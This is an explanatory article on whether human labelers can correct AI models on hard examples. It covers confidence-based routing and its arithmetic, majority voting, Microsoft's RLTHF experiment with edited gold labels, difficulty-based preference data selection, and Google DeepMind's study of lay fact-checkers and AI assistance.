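# When human labelers share the ignorance of the models they correct

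## Why correcting hard cases depends on what the labelers know

Human labels are judgments that people attach to examples so that a machine-learning model can learn from them or its developers can measure how good it is. The example might be a photograph, a factual claim or a pair of chatbot answers to a medical question, and the label might be "cat", "false" or "the second answer is better". Human labels cost money, and models can now produce many labels unaided, so developers often save money by having a model label the examples it handles easily and people label the rest. This deliberately leaves people with the hard examples, so the quality of their labels depends on whether they can answer the questions that the model gets wrong.

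### How human labels shape a model

People help train language models by writing example answers for them to imitate and by picking the better of two answers to the same request. Nobody can compare every answer a model will give, so developers fit a separate model, the reward model, to these choices. It gives each answer a score meant to predict human approval, and further training shifts the language model toward high-scoring answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides this procedure, known as RLHF, into collecting the feedback, fitting the reward model and optimizing against it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one part of a longer process today, alongside example answers and training on tasks with verifiable results. Because the reward model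 learns what raters approved, whether or not it was true, their mistakes become part of what the language model is trained to produce.

Developers also use labels to measure accuracy. They compare a model's answers with gold labels, the answers they treat as correct. A gold label can be wrong, and then a right answer counts as an error. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared human and AI judgments on 3,957 safety-related questions. They required gold labels to be at least 90% accurate, so up to one in ten could still be wrong.

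Human labelers are often lay raters, meaning paid annotators without training in the subject. An AI rater is a model that labels or grades examples in a person's place.

### Asking people only about the hard examples

The idea of saving human effort for hard examples comes from active learning, a field of research. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard loop. A developer trains a model on a small labeled set, scores a pool of unlabeled examples by how useful each label would be, asks a person to label the top-scoring one, adds the answer to the set and retrains. The simplest scoring rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the example on which the model's predicted probabilities are most evenly spread. If a spam filter gives one email a 99% chance of being spam and another a 51% chance, the 51%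 email goes to a person, because confirming that the other is spam would change the filter very little.

Language-model developers use the same loop. *OPV* (2025) is a model that looks for mistakes in long mathematical solutions. Researchers had it judge each solution repeatedly and measured how often its most common verdict came up. They sent the solutions with the least consistent verdicts to human experts, who marked where the error was and explained it.

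Targeted feedback here means human labels collected only on examples chosen because the model is uncertain or probably wrong. A common way to use it is confidence-based routing, in which the AI rater gives a confidence with each answer and a human label replaces the rater's label when that confidence is below a threshold. The examples below the threshold are the low-confidence slice.

This procedure does not check the human label. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) lists what active learning usually assumes: every example has one true label, the labeler (called an "oracle") supplies it without error, and all examples are equally hard or costly to label. The assumption of an error-free labeler failed badly in an early experiment by Lang and Baum, described in *A New Vision of Collaborative Active Learning* (Calma, Reitmaier and colleagues,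 2015). People were asked to name images of handwritten digits that a system had generated and could not classify. The images were blends of several digits, and people could not label them reliably either.

### Careless, divided or uninformed

Bad labels have different causes, and fixing one may not fix another. Some come from carelessness. Raters get tired or bored, and many are paid per example, which gives them a reason to cut corners, as Casper and colleagues point out. Better conditions reduce carelessness. Herde and colleagues cite a crowdsourcing study in which raising pay from 10 to 25 cents per question improved the answers.

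Other disputed labels reflect honest disagreement about values. Two attentive people can differ over whether a joke is offensive without either being mistaken. Gruber and colleagues want developers to keep such variation as information and separate it from annotation error, but the two are hard to tell apart. Casper and colleagues report that in several well-known RLHF projects, raters agreed with one another or with the researchers between 63% and 77% of the time. These rates alone don't show how much of the disagreement came from carelessness and how much from real differences of opinion.

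Raters also make mistakes when a question has a right answer and they are paying attention, but they don't know the answer. This cause of error determines whether targeted feedback on hard examples works. More time may not help. In one study that Casper and colleagues survey, people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors even with no time limit. Developers also can't count on raters to flag their own ignorance, because unskilled labelers often fail to notice their mistakes. This is known as the Dunning–Kruger effect, which Herde and colleagues say a large crowdsourcing study confirmed.

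When labelers lack the knowledge they need, one option is expert escalation, in which examples that lay raters or models cannot settle go to a specialist at a higher price. Another is scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks where good human judgment is scarce, expensive or unavailable.

### The arithmetic of routing

Suppose a developer routes a share *r* of all examples to people. On those examples the people are right with frequency *h* and the AI with frequency *a*. Everywhere else the AI's label stands and nothing changes. So:

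change in overall accuracy = *r* × (*h* − *a*)

Shi and colleagues write the same quantity as the AI errors that people fix minus the correct AI answers that people overwrite. Cases where both are right or both are wrong don't affect it. In their data, committees of three lay raters were right where Anthropic's Sonnet model was wrong on 12.7% of questions, and wrong where it was right on 15.5%. Sending every question to people would have lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points.

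Both accuracies in the formula apply only to the routed examples, so people's accuracy across the whole dataset does not settle the matter. An invented case illustrates this with two teams of raters and 1,000 examples, 200 of them in the low-confidence slice.

| | 800 confident examples | 200 low-confidence examples | All 1,000 | After routing the 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI rater | 90% right | 50% right | 82.0% | – |
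| Team A | 96% right | 40% right | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| Team B | 75% right | 70% right | 74.0% | 86.0% |

Team A is better than the AI over the whole dataset, yet routing to it lowers accuracy by two points, since 0.2 × (0.40 − 0.50) = −0.02. Team B is eight points worse than the AI overall and raises accuracy by four. A developer who tried out both teams on a random sample would hire the wrong one. (The best use of Team A would be the reverse of the usual plan: people on the 800 easy examples and the AI on the 200 hard ones, for 86.8%. It would also need four times as many human labels.)

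Research on "learning to defer", where a system decides case by case whether to hand a decision to a person, leads to the same conclusion. Where a model is unsure, people may be just as inaccurate, so it can be better to give them cases where the model is less unsure but they outperform it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) recounts this objection to routing by the model's confidence alone. According to *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021), the best rule is to hand over the examples where the model's error exceeds the human's by the most. In practice, though, a developer rarely knows the human error on an example before paying for the label.

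Human accuracy *h* also varies with what raters see on the screen. In the study by Shi and colleagues, on questions that Sonnet had answered wrongly, committees were right 36.7% of the time when working alone and 20.6% when the interface showed them three candidate answers from Sonnet. Their accuracy over all questions hardly changed (62.5% against 61.7%). There is no record that the researchers assigned participants to the two conditions at random, so the candidate answers may not have caused the drop. Still, it looks like over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's wrong answer that one would not have adopted without its help.

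### Why more raters may not help

The majority vote of three lay raters can be more or less reliable than a single rater, depending on how often each rater is right. Suppose each is right with probability *p* on a two-way question, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability *p*³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), for a total of 3*p*² − 2*p*³. At *p* = 0.7, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. At *p* = 0.4, it is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than asking one rater, and a majority of five is right only 31.7% of the time.

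The French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 that if independent voters each have a probability *p* above one half of being right, the majority becomes more reliable as voters are added, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. If *p* is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that competence depends on the kind of question. People are plausibly right more often than not across all the judgments they make, but wrong more often than not on confusing ones. The low-confidence slice is selected for questions that confuse the model. If the same questions also confuse people, the slice will be full of cases where *p* is low.

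The other weak point is the assumption that labelers are independent. Labelers who never speak to each other still share evidence, concepts and half-remembered facts, which push their answers the same way. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes. Philadelphia is a large, famous city in the state, and only a minority seem to have known that the capital is Harrisburg. Confidence-weighted labeling, which gives more weight to more confident or more reliable labelers (for instance, by the log-odds that each is right), does not fix the error in a case like this, because the people who were wrong were about as sure as those who were right.

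The same researchers found the effect among art professionals, whom they asked to estimate the prices of twentieth-century works. For a piece worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly placing it above $30,000, but the panel's majority did so only 10% of the time. All the professionals knew that expensive works are rare, and the majority vote counted that shared knowledge repeatedly.

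An average can hide this. If raters are right 90% of the time on half the questions in a slice and 30% of the time on the other half, where a common misconception misleads them, their average accuracy is 60%. For a majority vote of three independent raters, the formula gives 64.8% when applied to that average. Applying it to each half separately gives the true figure, 59.4%, which is slightly below a single rater's accuracy. With a very large panel, accuracy falls to 50% because the majority is always wrong on the half with the misconception and right on the rest.

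A misconception common among raters may well also be common in the text a model learned from. When the labelers and the model both get an example wrong, choosing between their answers can't correct it. Shi and colleagues measure this overlap by comparing it with what chance would give. People were right on 62.5% of questions and the AI on 65.3%, so if their errors had been unrelated, people would have been right and the AI wrong on about 21.7% of questions. The actual figure was 12.7%. Better methods of combining human and AI information don't remove the problem, because in the mathematical model of *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), even a person who uses the AI's information perfectly gains less from it the more it overlaps with their own.

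### Two conditions for a gain

The goal is complementarity, which means that a human and an AI are more accurate together than either is alone. Routing cases by confidence can achieve this only under two conditions, each of which corresponds to a term in the formula.

The model's confidence has to identify its errors, so that *a* is low in the slice sent to people. Good calibration does not guarantee this. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. A model that is right on 70% of questions and gives every answer 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for routing because no threshold separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Shi and colleagues found that rescaling the confidence scores could improve calibration without necessarily making errors easier to find.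 A standard measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is the chance that a randomly picked correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, which is 50% for guessing. It was 73% for Sonnet's stated confidence and 68% for that of Google's Gemini.

Human errors also have to fall on different examples from the model's, so that *h* stays high where *a* is low. In the same data, this condition held to a useful degree. A perfect selector, which always takes the right answer when either source has one, would have scored 78.0%, against 65.3% for Sonnet alone. The routing methods achieved almost none of that gain. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal and human–AI pairing. Even when they used the test results to pick the best routing rule for each combination, the average score was 0.3 points below that of using the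 better of the two sources alone.

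## Microsoft's targeted feedback method, which treats human labels as correct

Routing gained almost nothing in Shi and colleagues' data, but a team led by Microsoft researchers has reported large gains from targeted feedback. In their method, reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, an AI labels every example and people relabel only some of those it probably got wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) report in *RLTHF* that models trained with human labels on 6–7% of the data outperformed models trained on a fully human-labeled dataset. However, the researchers took the "human" labels from existing datasets instead of having people label anything new, and they counted those labels as correct.

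The examples are preference pairs, each with a prompt, two answers and a label marking the better one. Xu and colleagues used two public collections. HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, has about 161,000 training pairs of chatbot replies that crowdworkers compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. TL;DR, from OpenAI, has about 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts.

### How the method chooses pairs for people

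OpenAI's model GPT-4o first labels every pair, following a prompt that describes the task and the criteria for a good answer. The researchers then train a reward model on those labels. If it gives the chosen answer a score of *r*₁ and the rejected answer a score of *r*₂, its predicted probability that the chosen answer is better is

σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

Training adjusts the scores to make GPT-4o's choices as probable as possible. The researchers then rank all the pairs by the difference *d* = *r*₁ − *r*₂. A large positive *d* means that GPT-4o's label fits the patterns in its other labels. If *d* is near zero, the reward model found no clear pattern, and if it is strongly negative, the patterns favor the answer that GPT-4o rejected. GPT-4o's mistakes should therefore collect at the low end. (This differs from routing by the AI's stated confidence, which Google DeepMind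 tried in a fact-checking study.)

The ranking can only expose mistakes that are inconsistent with GPT-4o's other labels. If GPT-4o made the same mistake every time, the reward model would learn it and give those pairs a high *d*. As a safeguard, the method shows the user a sample from the top of the ranking, under 0.1% of the data. This check would probably catch a general misunderstanding of the task, but it could easily miss a consistent error on one topic.

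A plot of *d* in rank order has two sharp bends, and the method uses three points on the curve:

- The elbow is the upper bend. Pairs above it keep GPT-4o's label.
- The knee is the lower bend, below which GPT-4o's labels are much less accurate.
- The reflection point lies further down, where *d* is the negative of its value at the elbow. If the elbow is at 2, the reflection point is at −2. Beyond it, the method reverses GPT-4o's label without asking anyone.

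People start labeling at the reflection point. A new reward model is then trained on the human-labeled pairs, the pairs above the elbow, and some of those between the elbow and the knee. The back-off ratio sets how far short of the knee this selection stops, so a higher ratio gives cleaner but less varied data. The amplification ratio sets how many copies of each human-labeled pair go into the training set, so that the far more numerous AI labels don't outweigh them. By default, each human-labeled pair is included four times, and the back-off ratio falls from 60% in the first rounds to 10% in later ones. The new reward model ranks the pairs again, people label another batch, and the cycle repeats.

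For the main results, Xu and colleagues ran this process on a random quarter of each dataset, and humans labeled 4% of that quarter in each round. For HH-RLHF, this came to about 9,700 labels over six rounds, or 6% of the full dataset. The last reward model then labeled the whole dataset.

### Gains in measured accuracy

On test pairs from HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 74.7% for GPT-4o to 89.6% with 6% of the human labels. On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7%. When the researchers trained new reward models on the fully relabeled datasets, accuracy reached 91.8% on HH-RLHF and 89.6% on TL;DR.

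The same number of human labels improved accuracy much less when the pairs were chosen at random. At 6%, targeted selection gained 15.9 times as much accuracy per human label as random selection on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. The HH-RLHF ratio implies that random selection gained about one percentage point there.

The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. These runs started from the labels of a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, and lasted five rounds.

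| Reward model accuracy | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels without amplification or back-off | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

The human labels added less than one point without amplification and back-off. The large gain came from combining the labels with repetition and a cleaner training set.

The test pairs were separate from the training pairs, so the reward model had to generalize from the human labels. It can generalize from wrong labels too, particularly when each one counts four times. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that incorrect human labels are likely to affect later rounds, and they took an unusual step to prevent this in their experiment.

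### A reward model edited the human labels

When the method calls for asking a person about a pair, the experiment looks up the pair's label in the dataset. It also measures accuracy on test pairs against labels from the same source. This sets human accuracy, *h* in the routing formula *r* × (*h* − *a*), to 100% by definition. If a labeler didn't know the answer and recorded the wrong label, the experiment would still count that label as correct.

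Xu and colleagues edited the human labels before using them as the gold labels in all their experiments. According to an appendix, they trained a reward model on all the original labels and then reversed every label it disagreed with, which changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They did this because human errors fall among the same hard pairs that the method sends to people, which they thought penalized the method unfairly. They argue that people with fewer pairs to label would make fewer mistakes. That is plausible for mistakes caused by fatigue but not for those caused by ignorance, and the experiment did not test it.

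The procedure comes from *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, by Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024). They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, and on about 25% of the pairs, the models on average scored the rejected answer higher. They also had GPT-4 label a separate validation set. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs where the reward models supported that label most strongly, but on only 16.4% of the 500 where they supported it least. Reversing weakly supported labels therefore brings the gold labels closer to GPT-4's choices. It also makes the gold labels easier for another reward model to predict, which probably inflates the accuracy figures. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the original HH-RLHF labels and measured 68.45% accuracy on the original test labels. They used a different model and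 training method, so the editing may not explain the whole gap from 89.6%.

Many of the original labels seem to be wrong, but nobody knows how many. When Song and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro review randomly chosen training pairs, it flagged 14.9% of them. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of wrong labels at 39%. Stronger AI raters don't resolve the question, because they often disagree with each other. When Song and colleagues gave suspicious test pairs to models from three companies, all three agreed on only 48% of them.

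### How often the original labelers agreed

The two datasets account for both ends of the range of agreement rates that Casper and colleagues reported, with HH-RLHF at the low end. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected HH-RLHF. Anthropic's researchers picked crowdworkers mainly for the quality of their writing and let them decide what counted as helpful or harmful. On about 320 test pairs, the crowdworkers and researchers agreed about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers did not expect the workers to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work.

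OpenAI supervised its labelers more closely. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that labelers received paid training, an hourly wage and regular feedback. On one subset of summaries, they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more than the researchers agreed with one another (73%). Across the training data, two labelers agreed 72% of the time. Taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The formula for independent raters predicts 81%, although the researchers' own mistakes would also have limited the gain.

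Agreement was lowest on the hardest comparisons, at about 65% even among the researchers, and targeted feedback is likely to select many such pairs. Suppose people are right on 65% of the pairs they receive and the AI is right on half. Every 100 human labels would then fix a net 15 errors, but would appear to fix 50 in an experiment that treats people as always right. (Agreement is only a rough stand-in for accuracy, because the researchers could also be wrong.) Researchers who discussed comparisons with each other agreed much more often, about 95% of the time. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from missed details, though some people may simply have given way.

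It can be reasonable to trust a reward model over a single label, because the model learns from many labelers and their unrelated mistakes partly cancel out. Bai and colleagues found that their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. But mistakes that labelers share don't cancel out. In a separate test, the same reward model was confidently wrong on three pairs, each time favoring a polished but misleading answer over an honest admission of ignorance. One of the misleading answers gave the number of US presidential electors as 270, which is the number needed to win, instead of 538. Researchers had written that answer by hand, while the reward model had trained only on machine-written text, which may be why it failed. Still, reversing human labels to match a model like this could replace some correct labels with wrong ones.

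### Why it beat the fully human-labeled data

Xu and colleagues also tested how the labels affect a language model trained on them. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, making the chosen answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared the model's answers from before and after this training. A win rate of 50% for the trained model would mean no improvement.

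| Labels used for training | HH-RLHF win rate | TL;DR win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human labels after the reversals | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |

The main comparison uses the edited set in the fourth row as its "fully human" baseline. The original human labels did only 1.8 points better than GPT-4o's on HH-RLHF and 0.2 points better on TL;DR.

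Xu and colleagues attribute their method's lead to cleaner data. They argue that fully human-labeled datasets contain noise and bias, and that the back-off ratio keeps many of the doubtful pairs out of the reward model's training. The benefit of the reversals fits this explanation, but the explanation conflicts with using the edited labels as ground truth. By the study's measure, the edited human labels are 100% accurate and the method's reward models are wrong on roughly a tenth of test pairs, yet the labels scored as less accurate produced the better language model. Either many of the edited labels were still wrong, or consistent labels train a model better even when some are mistaken, and the experiment doesn't show which. The lead is also small. With 4,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so leads of 2.4 and 2.1 points are only about twice the standard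 error of the difference.

Treating the human label as correct makes more sense for the method's intended use. Microsoft meant the method for companies that adapt a model to their own style and rules and have their own specialists, whose time is expensive, do the labeling. A company's specialist is the authority on which tone the company wants, but can be wrong about which of two medical answers is true.

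### When difficult pairs make a model worse

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, recommend deleting pairs much like the ones that RLTHF sends to people. They measure a pair's difficulty by its validation loss. They split a dataset in half at random, train a model on each half with DPO and test it on the other half. Three random splits produce six models and three losses for each pair, which they average. The loss is −log σ(*m*), with

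*m* = β × [log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))]

Here π is the probability that the trained model gives an answer, π₀ is the probability before training and β is a constant. The loss is about 0.69 if *m* is zero, and higher if training on other pairs favored the rejected answer. A difficult pair is therefore one whose label conflicts with what the model learned from other pairs, and such pairs also tend to fall to the bottom of RLTHF's ranking.

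Selective DPO trains only on the easiest half of the UltraFeedback dataset, in order from easy to hard. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, it raised win rates by 9 to 16 percentage points over ordinary DPO. Mistral 7B went from 12.5% to 28.9% and Llama 3 8B from 15.5% to 25.3%. Some of the gain came from longer answers, since the two models gained 12.0 and 6.7 points on the benchmark's length-controlled score.

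Mislabeling could explain the harm, so Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the most difficult 40% of pairs in a smaller dataset, Argilla. If most of those labels had been wrong, performance should have recovered, but it did not. This is good evidence against mislabeling as the main cause, but a large minority of the labels could still be wrong. If 30% were wrong, reversing them all would make 70% wrong. In a narrower test, the researchers reversed only the UltraFeedback labels that a separate reward model flagged as mistaken, and win rates rose by just 0.6 and 0.4 points. Yet they describe the very hardest pairs as likely mislabeled. In one, the user asks for punctuation in a short phrase, and the label favors a reply that adds an unrequested travel essay over one that only punctuates the phrase.

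The researchers prefer the explanation that difficult pairs exceed what a model of a given size can learn. They trained three sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model on growing shares of the Argilla data, from easy to hard. The best share was 64% for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion. It is unclear why larger models would benefit from more of the hard pairs if their labels were simply wrong, although larger models might tolerate errors better. Deleting hard pairs can also hurt performance. Mistral scored 14.5% on a test of school mathematics after Selective DPO, against 30.4% after ordinary DPO. The researchers attribute this partly to answers in the wrong format and partly to the loss of mathematical examples.

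The study by Gao and colleagues can't show whether people would have labeled the difficult pairs correctly, because AI models produced the labels. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models assigned the scores that determine which answer counts as better in both UltraFeedback and Argilla.

A separate problem for targeted feedback is that correct labels on hard pairs may not help the model that trains on them. Researchers disagree about whether to keep such pairs. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) proposes keeping those on which a trained model barely favors the chosen answer. Pang and colleagues, who defined difficult pairs as those whose two answers had nearly equal scores, found that such pairs harmed models trained with DPO but helped models that simply learned to imitate the better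 answer. A developer who pays for careful labels on hard pairs could therefore waste them by using an unsuitable training method.

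## Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, where lay raters helped

Nobody labeled anything new in Microsoft's experiment, so the human labelers had no chance to make mistakes. For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), by contrast, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind paid lay raters to judge whether a chatbot's sentences were true, and scored their answers against those of trained fact-checkers. An AI rater was right more often than the lay raters overall. But the lay raters did better on the sentences where its confidence was lowest, and giving them those sentences raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

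In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given while the work was under way, Bridgers (2024) explained why the team had picked fact-checking. Chatbots' factual errors are a real safety problem, people already find them hard to catch, and the truth of a claim is less open to dispute than the quality of an answer. Bridgers described the arrangement as a sandwich, with lay raters at the bottom, the AI above them and expert fact-checkers on top. The team wanted to know whether the lay raters and the AI together could match the experts.

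### How the AI rater got its confidence

The 1,918 sentences came from replies that Google's Gemini chatbot, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. To protect users, Jain and colleagues illustrate the data with an invented example. A user asks why some lakes are green, the reply mentions phosphorus and nitrogen, and the sentence to check is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae."

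The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained on human-written fact-checks. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web for each one, picked out relevant quotes, explained what they showed and gave a verdict on every claim. A sentence counted as inaccurate if any claim in it was false.

The researchers ran the AI rater 50 times on each sentence and discarded runs with formatting errors, leaving an average of about 33 per sentence. The most common verdict became the AI's label, and the share of runs that gave it became the AI's confidence. If 20 of 33 runs gave the verdict "accurate", that became the label, with a confidence of 20/33, or 0.61. Because there were only two possible verdicts, confidence could never fall below 0.5. Confidence was fairly well calibrated, and accuracy rose with it, as routing requires.

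The lay raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. The researchers had screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. The raters took a short tutorial, passed a quiz on the instructions, and could then research each sentence on the web as they liked. In the first wave, 475 people rated the full set, and each sentence got 5.5 usable ratings on average. The researchers counted ratings of "unsupported" or "disputed" as "inaccurate". The majority verdict became the human label, and ties also counted as "inaccurate".

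### Thirty more right answers

Jain and colleagues sent people every sentence on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. There were 280 of them.

| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 low-confidence sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AI rater | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Lay raters, majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI rater, with lay raters on the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |

(An appendix gives the lay raters' majority vote on the full set as 84.7%, which is still below the AI.)

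The routing formula accounts for the gain. Of the 1,918 sentences, 280 (14.6%) went to people, who beat the AI on them by 10.8 percentage points. Overall accuracy should therefore rise by 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 points, and it did. The lay raters gave about 30 more right answers on those 280 sentences than the AI had.

That is a small gain, partly because people checked only the low-confidence slice, which contained 111 of the about 236 sentences the AI got wrong. The AI made the other 125 or so mistakes at higher confidence. Even if people had made no mistakes on the slice, overall accuracy would have reached only about 93.5%.

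The researchers tried different thresholds and chose 0.62, one of those that gave the highest combined accuracy. As the threshold rises, people receive more sentences, but the AI does better on each new batch. By about 0.74, routing sentences to people was no more accurate than using the AI alone.

They chose the threshold using the same 1,918 sentences they used to report the result. This inflates the result, because the best of many thresholds does well partly by luck. Jain and colleagues call this a key limitation. It probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since a range of thresholds worked, and in two later waves new human ratings again beat the AI on the same 280 sentences. But those waves also reused the AI's labels, so they would not reveal whether the AI happened to do unusually badly on these sentences.

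A later project, also led by Jain, avoided the problem by fitting its routing rules on one set of questions and testing them on another. On FACTS, a set of factual questions that take web searches to answer, Shi and colleagues found that lay raters added up to 5 points to the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. They added almost nothing to Gemini 3 Flash, which was right 89.2% of the time on its own. So lay raters can help on searchable facts even when the routing rules were fitted on other data, but they have less to fix when the AI is more accurate.

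The gold labels are a harder problem, because people made those as well. Three raters trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and the majority decided. The researchers reviewed some of these labels and found them very accurate. But trained and lay raters search the same web and can trust the same wrong page. If the AI judged such a sentence correctly, it would be marked wrong, while the lay raters would be marked right. Correcting the label would take a point from the lay raters and give one to the AI, so 15 such sentences among the 280 would be enough to erase the lay raters' lead of 30.

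Nothing in the study suggests that this happened. Mistakes in the gold labels that were unrelated to anyone else's would make the lay raters' lead look smaller than it was. But 15 in 280 is about 5%, and error rates like that are common in this field. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) rechecked 1,749 fact-checking examples and found 6.7% mislabeled and another 9.1% ambiguous.

### Which parts of the AI's work to show

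The AI rater had already searched the web and collected quotes, so it could also serve as an assistant to the people correcting it. It was unclear whether this would help, because the assistant was less accurate on these sentences than the people it would assist, and it might lead them to abandon correct answers.

In a second wave, Jain and colleagues split their raters into ten separate groups of about 72. One group worked unassisted. The others saw different parts of the AI's output, always with a warning that it could be misleading. The results below are for individual raters on the 280 sentences, because there were too few ratings for a useful majority vote.

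| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. The 71.3% in the first row matches the majority vote from the first wave only by coincidence.)

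Search results with quoted evidence helped raters where the AI was right and did no measurable harm where it was wrong. The quotes were copied word for word from web pages and linked to them, and raters had to draw their own conclusions. Jain and colleagues point out that an AI with the wrong verdict may still have found good evidence, which a person can interpret correctly.

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts made raters much more accurate when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, their accuracy dropped by more than 16 points, to below chance. This over-reliance cancelled most of the benefit. Raters also over-relied on the AI, though less severely, when they saw only its overall verdict and confidence, without reasons. When they saw the verdict alone, the drop in accuracy was not statistically significant.

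The best display for uncertain cases may not be the best in general. Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time. If raters reacted to the AI on all of them as they did on the slice, they would be right about 81% of the time with the full output and about 77% with the evidence alone. The full output helps raters more than the evidence alone when the AI is usually right, but routing selects sentences where it is often wrong.

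Two other displays made little difference. Raters did about as well with raw search results, without selected quotes, as they did with nothing. The same was true when they saw a "debate" between two outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. The debate had twice as much text as any other display, and the researchers suspect that many raters stopped reading.

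Showing raters evidence was the only one of nine forms of assistance that significantly improved overall accuracy, with a p-value of 0.023. Testing nine forms makes a chance success more likely, and a standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.006. Showing evidence was also not significantly better than most of the other forms. When the researchers repeated the comparison with raters who could earn a bonus, evidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.4%, which was not significant either. The harm from showing reasoning and verdicts is better established, since its p-value was below 0.001 and it appeared again among the raters who could earn a bonus.

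It also fits an earlier study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), in which 80 people judged claims that others had written to be hard to check. Some participants saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and others saw an explanation by ChatGPT that included its verdict. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the explanations took well under half the time to read. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation were right only 35% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw the passages and 49% for those who saw neither.

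Some of those readers said they knew nothing about the topic and so had trusted ChatGPT. It is reasonable to trust a source that is usually right, but this is a bad habit in someone hired to catch that source's mistakes.

Si and colleagues tried two ways of reducing people's overreliance on ChatGPT's explanations. Showing an explanation for each side raised accuracy to 56% where ChatGPT's single explanation had been wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where that explanation had been right. When people saw the passages together with the single explanation, their accuracy reached only 43% where the explanation was wrong, so the evidence did not undo the harm from seeing a wrong verdict.

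Shi and colleagues found a larger drop in accuracy on the FACTS questions. Majority votes of lay raters were right 80.4% of the time without help and 53.3% when they saw candidate answers from a Sonnet model that could not search the web. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but a 27-point gap is hard to explain that way. These raters could apparently find the answers themselves but accepted worse ones from the model.

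### Practice did more than assistance

To get enough ratings for a majority vote, Jain and colleagues ran the evidence display again and opened it to everyone in their pool. Individual raters were now right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences, and the majority vote was right on 84.5%. When the majority votes replaced the AI's labels on those sentences, accuracy on the full set reached 91.3%, the best result in the study.

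If five raters were each right 75.1% of the time and erred independently, their majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. The actual vote, with roughly that many raters, was right 84.5% of the time, so the raters shared some errors. But many of their errors cancelled out, which would not have happened if a common misconception had caused most of them.

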